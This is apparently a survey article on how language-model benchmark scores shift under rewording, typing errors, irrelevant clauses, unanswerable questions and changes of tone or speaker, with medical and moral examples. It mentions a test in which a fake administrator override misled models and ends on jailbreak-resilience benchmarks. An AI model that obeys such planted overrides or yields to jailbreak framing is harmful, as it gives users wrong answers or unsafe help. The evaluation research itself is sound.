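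A developer who can choose the wording has more scope to raise a model's rank. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six small embedding models, the kind used in search, with about 40 instructions for each of 11 tasks. One model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best instructions and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six could come first if it used its best instructions and the others used their worst, but no public ranking would let a developer choose the instructions for competing models.

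### How much comes from the marking?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid marking creates much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt changes. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the labels of the answer options but not the questions. On multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. They compared this method with using a judge model to mark written answers.

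On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% with the conventional method, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with that method and 0.5 points with a judge model. For four open models, using the judge raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA, the correlation for the same models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. A judge model isn't always necessary, since on the mathematics benchmark MATH a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave equally stable rankings (0.96 for both).

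*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also supports the idea that the wording of answers distorts scores based on probabilities. It scored each answer option by its most probable paraphrase, which narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores for four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

Individual results still changed under the better marking. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict changed under at least one template for 27% of the questions overall and 48% of those from GPQA. Average scores stayed steady because gains and losses largely cancelled out. Some of the changes may be random, since the study didn't repeat identical prompts to check, although having the models always choose their most likely next word should have limited this. The templates also contained no typing errors,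 so the study can't show that marking explains the damage those cause.

Marking probably explains part of the worst result in *Brittlebench*. The models could reason freely, but the marking program read only a letter inside a specified tag. When the prompt contained solved examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%. Random guessing would score 20% to 25% on most of these benchmarks, so the program probably couldn't read many of the answers. This is a failure for software that depends on the tag, but it's poor evidence that quotation marks made the model worse at answering the questions. The effect of typing errors is harder to explain this way, because they hurt every model, including those that coped well with padding. Publishing the share of unreadable answers for each version would help show how much marking affected the scores.

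### Does robustness come with skill?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) make a different objection in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They argue that models become robust on a task once they master it, so measuring robustness separately may not deserve so much effort.

One study tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets, with each item in 24 versions. The versions combined two phrasings, two numbers of solved examples, three levels of random noise in the text and two temperatures. A model counted as robust on an item only if it gave the same answer in all 24 versions. Across the combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in this robustness. On IMDB film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and robust on 81% to 94% of items. If each version had an independent chance of success equal to the model's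 accuracy, the models would have been robust on only 33% to 54% of items.

Beating that baseline is less impressive than it sounds, because any model whose mistakes cluster on particular items will beat it, and the best models' mistakes clustered this way on *Humanity's First Exam*. The 92.4% also reflects the wide range of datasets, from simple film reviews to graduate-level science. People usually choose between several models for one task, and in that case accuracy can be a poor guide to robustness. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B had nearly the same accuracy (about 94%), but the larger model was robust on 78% of items and the smaller one on 56%.

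High accuracy on a task is therefore a reason to expect fairly consistent answers, but it can't replace a direct comparison of the candidates. Even on the film reviews, 6% to 19% of items got a different answer in at least one version. Differences in temperature may account for some of these changes. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues didn't test closed models and caution against extending their results to such models.

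A model's size is a worse guide to its robustness than its accuracy is. In the ServiceNow study, the two models with 8 billion parameters came third and last, with overall scores of 89.4 and 69.5. However, larger models did better within the GPT-5, Gemma and GPT-OSS families. *LANTERN* (2026), which tested typing errors and other changes on older open models, found no clear link between size and robustness. But in the study of small decision models, errors in 20% of characters changed 16% of answers at 0.8 billion parameters and 6% at 9 billion.

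Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more points on MMLU when words changed (a correlation of 0.84), but smaller models lost more on the other two benchmarks. Much of the MMLU correlation is probably due to the weakest models already scoring near chance, which left little room for their scores to fall. Llama 3.2 1B started at 25.7%, about what random guessing would score, and lost 0.9 points.

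### Newer models

Typing errors still affected at least one leading model from 2026. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) simulated typing errors at a rate of 10% on four benchmarks of reading, common sense and mathematics. GPT-5.4 averaged 90.8% on the clean questions and lost 9.3 points when the errors were added, compared with 8.0 points for the much older GPT-4o. The GPT-4o result comes from only 100 questions per benchmark, so the difference between the two models is too small to mean much. Still, the comparison suggests that GPT-5.4's higher accuracy brought no obvious gain in robustness to typing errors.

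More reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points in its thinking mode, with a 23-point loss on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Romanou and colleagues found that when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning first, its average loss from three word-level changes fell only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

There appear to be no published results of this kind yet for GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. *Humanity's First Exam* reports scores for models from all three families, but those scores don't measure how the models handle typing errors or a new layout.

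## Irrelevant details, changed facts and questions with no answer

Some tests alter the facts in a question, rather than its spelling or layout, to find out whether a system relies on the parts that determine the answer. The tester can add an irrelevant detail, such as the number of carriages on the train in the earlier example. The tester can also change a fact so that the correct answer changes, or remove or contradict one so that the question has no answer.

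A system that never changes its answer would pass every same-answer test. Suppose it has memorised that the train takes 1 hour 45 minutes. It will be right on the original, the rewording, the version with typing errors and the version with eight carriages, so its robustness gap and flip rate are zero and its all-correct score is 100%. It would fail if the times changed. Changed-answer tests, however, can miss a system that calculates with every number it finds, because it can handle new times and still fail when the question mentions the carriages.

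| How the system answers | Irrelevant number added | Departure time changed | Arrival time removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a memorised answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Calculates with every number | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Refuses any question that looks altered | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Uses only the facts that matter | Right | Right | Right |

Testers therefore need both kinds of test on the same items.

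### Unrelated text before the question

The crudest kind of irrelevant detail is text unrelated to the question. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 21,000 characters of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA Verified. They tested eight models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Each model attempted every question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts.

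For question i, Δᵢ is the success rate with the text minus the success rate without it. The average of Δᵢ is the ordinary change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also calculate what they call instability, which ignores the direction of each change:

instability = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

If the success rate on one question falls from 100% to 60% and the rate on another rises from 40% to 80%, the average change is zero and the instability is 40 points. The paper describes its results as "prediction flips", but instability is the average size of the changes in success rates, not the share of questions whose result changed. On MMLU-Pro, the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most together accounted for 88.3% of the total instability.

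These are the MMLU-Pro results. The last two columns are in percentage points, after subtracting an estimate of what chance alone would produce.

| Model | Accuracy without text | Average change | Instability | Average drop in the worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
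| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

To estimate the effect of chance, Zhang and colleagues drew both groups from the attempts without extra text. For GPT-5.5, this produced an instability of 2.2 points, so subtracting it removes almost half of the 4.6 points they had observed.

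Choosing the worst-hit tenth of questions after seeing the results also exaggerates the damage. A further check used half of the attempts to choose those questions and the other half to measure the drop. The drops were slightly larger than those in the table (12.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 51.8 for Mistral Large 3), so the effect is real.

Average accuracy wasn't always stable either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 on SimpleQA.

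The affected questions were mostly different for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, and their lists of worst-hit questions overlapped only a little more than random lists would. Noise can't explain this, because each model's own pattern was fairly repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.73 between the changes in one half of its attempts and those in the other half. A tester therefore can't find the fragile questions with one model and reuse the list for another. Results on ambiguous questions were no more likely to change. Results on questions where a model was already unsure tended to change more, but in either direction.

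Real web pages and earlier question-and-answer turns had similar effects on GPT-5.4, so the result is relevant to long chats. When GPT-4.1 wrote out its reasoning first, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the drop in its worst-hit tenth shrank from 19.7 to 6.4. The figures in the table are therefore probably too pessimistic for these models when reasoning is switched on.

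### New numbers in old problems

The best-known test of changed facts is GSM-Symbolic, introduced by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. Each variable has a permitted range, and conditions keep the problem sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. A program fills in each template 50 times and calculates the new answers. The researchers reviewed ten samples from each template by hand, and later rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

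Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some original problems had leaked into the models' training data, and hypothesised that the models were copying reasoning steps from that data instead of reasoning logically.

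The statistics for this part of the study are weak. The group tested whether scores on the 50 new sets differed from the original score, but treated the original score as exact even though it came from only 100 questions. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reanalysed the published scores, allowing for uncertainty in both the original and new results, and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did worse on the new versions and one, Llama 3 8B, did better. Two of those four results are doubtful because of what looks like a copying error. The published table gives the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B exactly the same scores on the new problems as their instruction-trained versions, although their scores on the original problems clearly differ.

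Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of the paper that extensive statistical testing would add little to its main focus. They accepted that the results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions.

The new problems also contain larger numbers. In one template, the original total was 62 toys, but the range allowed for new versions was 100 to 500. An ICLR Blogposts article estimated that arithmetic errors alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on that template by 4.5 points, compared with its overall drop of 5.9 points. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers were larger across the whole dataset. Their reanalysis found a significant change in only 8 of 20 open models, and after they adjusted for the size of the numbers, four of those eight no longer showed a significant drop.

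These results are poor evidence that the models were reciting memorised answers. A system that had only memorised the original questions would have failed nearly every new version, and none of the stronger models came close to failing that often.

### A clause that looks relevant

Mirzadeh and colleagues got a more striking result with GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause to each math problem that seems relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, since the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

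The same study also includes ordinary GSM-Symbolic problems with an added clause that does change the calculation. The middle column below shows scores on these problems for comparison.

| Model | No extra clause | Clause that matters | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 94.3% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 80.7% | 30.0% |
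| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 63.4% | 18.0% |

GPT-4o's score fell by one point when the added clause was relevant and by almost 32 points when it was irrelevant. Both figures would be explained if the model tends to turn every statement into arithmetic, a problem that a tester who added only relevant clauses would have missed. The smaller models' scores fell on both sets, so they had difficulty with extra steps too. ICLR Blogposts found that the drop with irrelevant clauses was statistically significant for all 25 models.

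The remaining dispute is whether the clauses were really irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a reasonable reader might assume a detail is there for a purpose. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released GSM-NoOp, so the post used 945 new clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6 and checked by GPT-5.5. With all the clauses, the drop was almost the same as in the original study. With only the 117 that GPT-5.5 judged truly irrelevant, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

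This is good evidence that the original drop was partly due to how the models interpreted the clauses, but the filter was strict. It removed a clause about last month's sale price, which few people would use to work out today's bill. A language model may also label a clause "ambiguous" for the same reason that another model misuses it, in which case the filter removes the very clauses that cause errors. The two models that checked the clauses agreed only weakly (0.32, where 1 is perfect), and the second would have kept 36% of them instead of 12%. The drop was negligible with either selection, but 117 questions are too few to rule out a loss of three or four points. People would also be better than language models at judging what a human reader would assume.

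Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for where this failure occurs inside Llama 3.3 70B. They found signs that the model solves word problems in four stages: it strips away the story, chooses the operations, fills in the numbers and calculates. The irrelevant clause disrupted the choice of operations, and strengthening a small group of the model's internal components at that stage corrected about half of the failures. Neutral control clauses with the same length and numbers distracted the model less, so the content of the clause matters as well as the extra numbers. However, the model would choose the same wrong operation whether it misunderstood the clause or reasonably guessed that it was important.

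Irrelevant details generally seem to distract models more when they are closer to the question. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that accuracy fell and reasoning became longer as this similarity increased. In *DAGGER* (2026), a test of Bengali mathematics problems, the most harmful additions were quantities belonging to something related to the problem's subject. Models trained to reason still lost 14 to 20 points there. This may be why 21,000 characters of gibberish barely changed most averages, while a few words about small kiwis changed them a lot.

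### When the right option disappears

Testers can also change a multiple-choice question by removing its correct answer. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) took 100 questions from the medical exam benchmark MedQA and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models answered those 68 questions in their original and changed forms.

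The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini, also a reasoning model, fell from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55 to 29, and the other three models lost between 18 and 25 answers each. Bedi and colleagues argue that both forms of the questions require the same clinical reasoning, so they conclude that the models rely on familiar answer patterns more than their benchmark scores suggest.

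That last assumption is doubtful. Many medical questions ask for the best available option, so in the original form a candidate only has to see that one option is better than the rest. The altered form also requires deciding that the best remaining option isn't good enough, compared with everything a doctor might do. For this reason, *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls*, a guide to writing exam questions, warns against making "none of the above" the correct answer when the options are a matter of judgement.

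The change probably makes questions harder for people, but nobody tested people on these 68 questions. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* reviews earlier research on the format. One study found that it made questions harder and worse at separating strong students from weak ones. Another, covering 20 college tests, found them only slightly harder and about as good at separating students. Neither result provides a human figure comparable to Llama's drop of 38 percentage points, especially since ordinary exams include many questions in which "none of the above" is wrong.

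DeepSeek-R1 found the intended answer to 57 of the altered questions, so most of them were solvable, and unfair questions can't account for all of Llama's 39 errors. But Llama might avoid "none of the other answers" because it is seldom correct in exams. A tester could check this by replacing a wrong option with the phrase in the same questions, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. A model that avoids the phrase would do well on that version and badly when the phrase is correct. If people also answered both versions, the tester could distinguish a difficult format from a weakness in the models.

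### Conflicting instructions and impossible questions

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) combines tests where the answer should stay the same with questions that have no answer. It starts from the original versions of the 100 GSM8K problems used in GSM-Symbolic. Six kinds of change should not affect the answer: paraphrases, typing errors, layout changes, irrelevant sentences, padding and conflicting instructions. Each is applied at five strengths. A seventh kind makes the problem unanswerable. Automatic checks accepted 4,473 of 5,673 altered problems, and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini answered them.

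Grading the strength of a change allows a tester to find where a model starts to fail. Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the lowest level k at which

accuracy at level k < 0.80 × accuracy on the unaltered problems

Irrelevant sentences pushed only GPT-4o mini below this line, at the mildest level. Conflicting instructions pushed all four models below it. The instructions range from a gentle suggestion at level 1, through a hint to use the wrong operation at level 2, to a fake administrator override at level 5. GPT-4o mini fell below the line at level 2, Phi-4-mini at level 4, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash only at level 5. The result for GPT-4o mini is the most worrying for everyday use, because an honest user could easily include a mistaken hint. A fake override is closer to an attack, and it isn't always clear that a model should disregard an explicit instruction.

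For the unanswerable problems, a judge model gave each reply a score between 0 (a confident answer) and 1 (a clear statement that the question has no answer). The average scores varied widely with the reason:

| Why the question has no answer | Lowest and highest model scores |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 0.92–0.95 |
| It cites fabricated evidence | 0.78–0.90 |
| Nobody can know the value yet | 0.36–0.74 |
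| It refers to something invented | 0.33–0.67 |
| Its premise is impossible | 0.07–0.47 |

An impossible premise might be that a shop with 12 apples sells 20 of them at 50 cents each. Multiplying gives $10, but the sale can't happen. On such problems, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini nearly always did the arithmetic and scored only 0.07 to 0.08. Phi-4-mini, the weakest model on the unaltered problems, scored 0.47.

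The prompt's instruction to return a final numerical answer in a fixed format probably contributed to this. It can't be the whole explanation, because the models did point out missing information under the same prompt. The judge was GPT-4o mini, one of the models under test, and no human checked a sample of its verdicts.

Golsefid's overall curves also need careful interpretation. Averaged over all seven kinds of change, o4-mini's accuracy declines gently from 98% on the unaltered problems, then drops sharply to 65% at level 5. Much of that drop comes from labelling impossible premises "level 5". The five reasons in the table have no natural order of severity, and numbering them differently would move the drop to another level.

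The study never changes a problem so that a different number becomes the correct answer. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and a model that had memorised the 100 answers could pass all six kinds of same-answer test. Using GSM-Symbolic's new numbers for the same problems would close this gap. The answerable problems are still a useful check on the unanswerable ones, because a model that refused everything would score 1 on every row of the table above. The o4-mini model scored at least 0.96 on paraphrases, typing errors and layout, so it wasn't refusing indiscriminately.

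## Changes of tone, speaker and story

Framing tests change how someone presents a request but keep the facts that should decide the answer. Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase, and a customer asks about a kettle bought 20 days ago. Different versions of the test might make the customer polite or furious, have a relative write on the customer's behalf, start the message with the purchase or with the broken switch, or give the kettle to a character in a story. The 30-day rule gives the same result in every version, so a system that approves only the polite request is responding to something irrelevant to the rule.

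In most framing tests, the model should give the same answer when the tone, speaker or viewpoint changes. These tests are harder to check than tests with typing errors because such changes can carry real information.

### When the speaker should matter

*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a shop policy in which the speaker's identity matters for one rule but not for another. Customers can't combine discount codes with other promotions, whoever asks. But staff may share account details only with the verified account holder, so a model should tell the account holder which email address is on file and refuse to tell a roommate. Changing the speaker therefore creates a same-answer test under the first rule and a changed-answer test under the second.

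A change of tone can also change the correct answer. In another task from the same benchmark, the system must assign a priority to a support ticket, and the stated rule adds one level if the customer is angry. A tester who rewrote a calm ticket in an angry tone and expected the same priority would mark correct answers as failures.

Medicine often has no written rule to consult. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same description of two weeks of headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and seeing spots. Only the patient's stated age and gender changed, and each model answered each version 30 times. For 25-year-olds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency room in 96.7% of runs for men and 6.7% for women. The rates were 66.7% and 6.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23.3% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. For 65-year-olds, none of the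 models treated men and women differently.

The models often diagnosed the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, raised pressure around the brain without a known cause. The condition is five to nine times as common in women as in men, so gender is relevant to the diagnosis. Wong argues that gender should not lower the urgency, because the condition can cause permanent loss of sight and these symptoms need urgent investigation whatever the cause. A detail can therefore be relevant to one part of an answer and irrelevant to another, so the tester has to state its expected effect on each part.

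No clinicians answered Wong's questions, so the study can't establish which referral rate is right. Many of the replies that recommended a doctor's appointment also called for prompt or urgent evaluation. The 30 answers to one description show how a model responds to that description, but it may respond differently to other symptoms.

### Patients' messages

The best-known framing study in medicine is *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025). It used 61 summaries of cancer patients with questions attached and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions specific to one gender. The researchers made nine changes to each message. Two changed or removed the patient's gender, five changed the typing or layout, and two changed the tone, making the message either hesitant ("uncertain") or more dramatic or informal ("colourful").

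Four models answered the messages: GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. The group recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or have a test or other resource. They also asked the models the original questions again and subtracted the resulting changes. The table shows the remaining effect on advice about managing at home, in percentage points.

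| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
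| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column uses clinicians' answers, which were available for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit ones. Advice about visits and tests changed less, by at most 7 points.

MIT News, in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, described the main result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to self-manage, but in the paper that figure counts changes in both directions. With a colourful tone, for example, about half of the extra changes were towards more care. The models' overall accuracy on these messages therefore didn't change, even though they told more patients who needed care to stay at home. A tester who looked only at average accuracy would have missed these more dangerous errors.

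The group also tested diagnosis on 1,333 written cases, and accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points under every change they tried. The average drop was nearly the same whether the models read the case as plain text (7.5 points) or learned about it over several turns (7.6 points). The group concludes that the problem is worse in conversation, but the different task or cases probably explain the larger effect better.

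### Did the medical facts stay the same?

Changing the tone of a message can easily alter the symptom it describes. To build a related dataset, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (*The MedPerturb Dataset*, 2025) told a language model to make messages colourful with words such as "really" and "very", and uncertain with words such as "possibly" and "sort of". Someone who is "really very tired" may be more ill than someone who is tired, and "possibly some chest pain" is a different report from "chest pain". Changing a patient's gender raises a similar problem. A filter for gendered conditions would catch no word in Wong's headache case, yet gender affects which diagnosis is most likely.

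In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians answer the same three questions about original and altered cases. No physician saw two versions of the same case, and the answer key was the majority answer of three physicians to the original. GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more than the average physician (90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the tone was colourful, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.9 points.

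The group then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the change. This removes many variants in which the rewriting altered something important. Averaged over two changes of gender and two of tone, the models' accuracy still fell:

| Model | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
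| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on these cases, but that isn't a fair comparison with the models. Selecting cases on which most physicians gave the same answer twice almost guarantees that physicians will look consistent. The selection is still a useful check on the variants, and it makes faulty rewriting an unlikely explanation for the large drops for Qwen and DeepSeek. Faulty rewriting could more easily explain the smaller drops, because two cases can differ medically and still lead to the same yes-or-no advice.

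The two studies also differ on the direction of the errors. *The Medium is the Message* emphasises patients who lose care they need, while *Sense and Sensitivity* finds that most models recommend unnecessary care more often than physicians do, and that altered messages often make this worse. The studies tested different models, and neither supports a general rule that informal messages lead to less care.

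Presentation also affects people's judgments. In *MedPerturb*, 36 medical students answered questions about cases in their original form, as AI-generated conversations, and as AI-written summaries of those conversations. With the summaries, the students recommended managing the case at home over 30% more often, while the models' average recommendations barely changed. The summaries may have left out important symptoms, in which case the students were right to change their recommendations and the models' stability was a weakness.

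### Asking whether a treatment works

Patients also reveal what they expect in how they phrase their questions. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked paired questions, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Both questions in a pair came with the same summaries, so the answers should have reached the same conclusion about the treatment. A judge model classified each answer as saying that the treatment raised, lowered or did not change the medical outcome, or that its effect was uncertain.

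The two answers agreed in 72.0% of pairs. When Yun and colleagues asked the positive question twice, the answers agreed 76.2% of the time. For a single question, the framing therefore added about 4 points of disagreement to the 24 points caused by ordinary inconsistency. Without this baseline, the wording would seem to have changed more than a quarter of the conclusions. The framing effect is statistically clear, and it grew in longer conversations in which the patient kept pressing the same view. The study didn't repeat the negative questions, so the estimate of 4 points would change if the models were more or less consistent on those.

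### One rule in several wordings

The tasks in TypedBench, unlike requests for medical advice, have answers that follow from written rules. The benchmark covers "System One" models, which give a probability for each of a fixed set of answers and write no text. Their sensitivity to wording therefore cannot be explained by the misreading of free-text answers, a problem Hua and colleagues identified. Sharma and colleagues generate each item from a template, and a program applies the rule to find the correct answer.

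The ticket task described above is the hardest. The priority runs from 0 to 4, starting at 0, 1 or 2 depending on the problem and rising by one for an angry customer and by another one for a gold or enterprise customer. Sharma and colleagues wrote the rule in a standard form and five paraphrases, and ran every model on the same 500 tickets under each wording. They report the median, lowest and highest scores over these "friendly" wordings. Gemma and Qwen, which are general language models, had to choose from the same options.

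| Model | Median | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 87.4% | 70.8% to 94.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 64.0% to 71.0% |
| Kev 9B | 56.5% | 47.6% to 66.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.1% | 33.2% to 58.4% |
| Kev 4B | 44.6% | 38.2% to 52.8% |
| Laya (English version) | 34.3% | 22.0% to 37.2% |

Jev, a commercial model, clearly has the highest median score, but its score with the least favourable paraphrase is no higher than Gemma's with the most favourable. A company that tested Jev on tickets with only one wording could have reported anything from 71% to 95%. This 24-point range is specific to the task, since Jev's range was only 1.4 points when it had to recognise phishing emails.

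The 500 tickets come from only 15 templates, which makes the ranges less precise than they look. If the templates are about equally common, a wording that leads a model to misread one template affects about 33 tickets, or nearly 7 points. Three or four misread templates could account for Jev's whole range.

For tasks with named options, such as choosing the department for a ticket, Sharma and colleagues also changed the criteria. One version removed the description of each option, and a vague version replaced every description with "An option." A low score on the vague version may be the tester's fault, because the model no longer has the definitions it needs.

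Sharma and colleagues report misleading wordings separately from the friendly range. These wordings lowered Jev's score on ticket priority further. One adds the hint that most tickets are routine, so 1 is the typical answer. Another leaves out the definitions of the two lowest urgency levels. The first tests whether a model can ignore a bad hint, but the second also removes information. Combining them with the paraphrases in one worst-case score would hide this difference.

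Wording can also change how sure someone has to be before saying yes. Jev's accuracy fell by 23 points when the question changed from whether an email was phishing to "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" The benchmark treats these questions as exact opposites, but a cautious person might reasonably decline to call an email safe even if they aren't convinced it is an attack.

### Who tells the story?

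Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so testers usually measure whether a model's verdict changes, not whether it is right. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 personal conflicts collected from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B chose among verdicts such as "self at fault", "other at fault" and "no one at fault".

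Small edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Adding lines meant to sway the judgement, such as a claim that friends agreed with the writer, changed 10.8%. Changing the point of view, either to the third person or to a first-person version without the forum's usual language, changed 24.3%.

The study compares these figures with a "noise floor" of 8.3%, the share of conflicts on which a model's verdicts differed at least once in three runs of the original. Chance alone would produce a flip rate below 8.3%, because three runs have more chances to disagree than the single comparison behind each flip rate. The small edits may therefore have had a slight real effect. The effect of viewpoint is well above even 8.3%.

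It is less clear what this effect means. Two people checked 100 of the altered accounts and judged that all kept the central conflict. But a first-person account is one party's version of events, while a third-person account reads like a neutral report, so a sensible reader might trust the second more and reach a different verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new viewpoint can change how intentional an action seems or how close the people are. The rewriting was also clumsy in places. For example, a story about an ex-boyfriend's old gaming chair became one about "the main person" and "their partner".

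The instructions may also explain part of the change, because the study tailored its evaluation prompts to each format. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, which sets a model's general behaviour, changed 22.5% of verdicts on unaltered stories. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%.

Verdicts changed most often when blame was unclear. Across all the changes to the stories, models switched away from a verdict of "no one at fault" 54.0% of the time, but from "other at fault" only 8.9% of the time. People who ask for advice about a finely balanced quarrel are therefore the most likely to get an answer that depends on how they tell the story. Humans might also waver on such cases, but the study did not test them for comparison.

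Changing the viewpoint can also change whose action the model is judging. *ABHBench* (2026) puts the model in the role of an android that has to act, and compares this with the same situation told about someone else. In one decision, Mistral Small 3.2 chose to shoot in 39.0% of first-person runs and 91.5% of third-person runs, while the other six models changed little. Across the benchmark, the direction of the change depended on the model, so a tester can't correct third-person results with a standard adjustment. Stories may also affect a model's later answers. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) reports that reading dark stories lowered several models' accuracy on later moral questions, and that first-person stories lowered it more than equivalent third-person descriptions.

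### Refusals as a measurement problem

Safety tests use the same design as other framing tests. The tester makes a harmful request plainly, then makes the same request with a different framing. The system should withhold the harmful help both times.

MLCommons's AILuminate benchmarks compare a system's safety on plain prompts with its safety on jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get past its safeguards. In the basic safety test, the system answers plain prompts about a range of hazards, and a judge model marks each answer as violating the safety rules or not. The share of non-violating answers is the baseline safety score, which MLCommons converts into a grade from Poor to Excellent. A second test covers the same kinds of hazard with jailbreaks. The Resilience Gap is the drop in safety score from the first test to the second, so a system that scores 80% on the plain prompts and 60%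 on the altered ones has a gap of 20 percentage points.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft release, tested 39 text systems with 1,200 prompts in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons reports that all 39 scored below their baselines and that the average score fell by 19.8%. Twenty-nine systems dropped by one grade, six dropped by two, and four kept the same grade because their scores fell too little to lower it. MLCommons doesn't identify the systems, so a buyer can't use these results to choose one.

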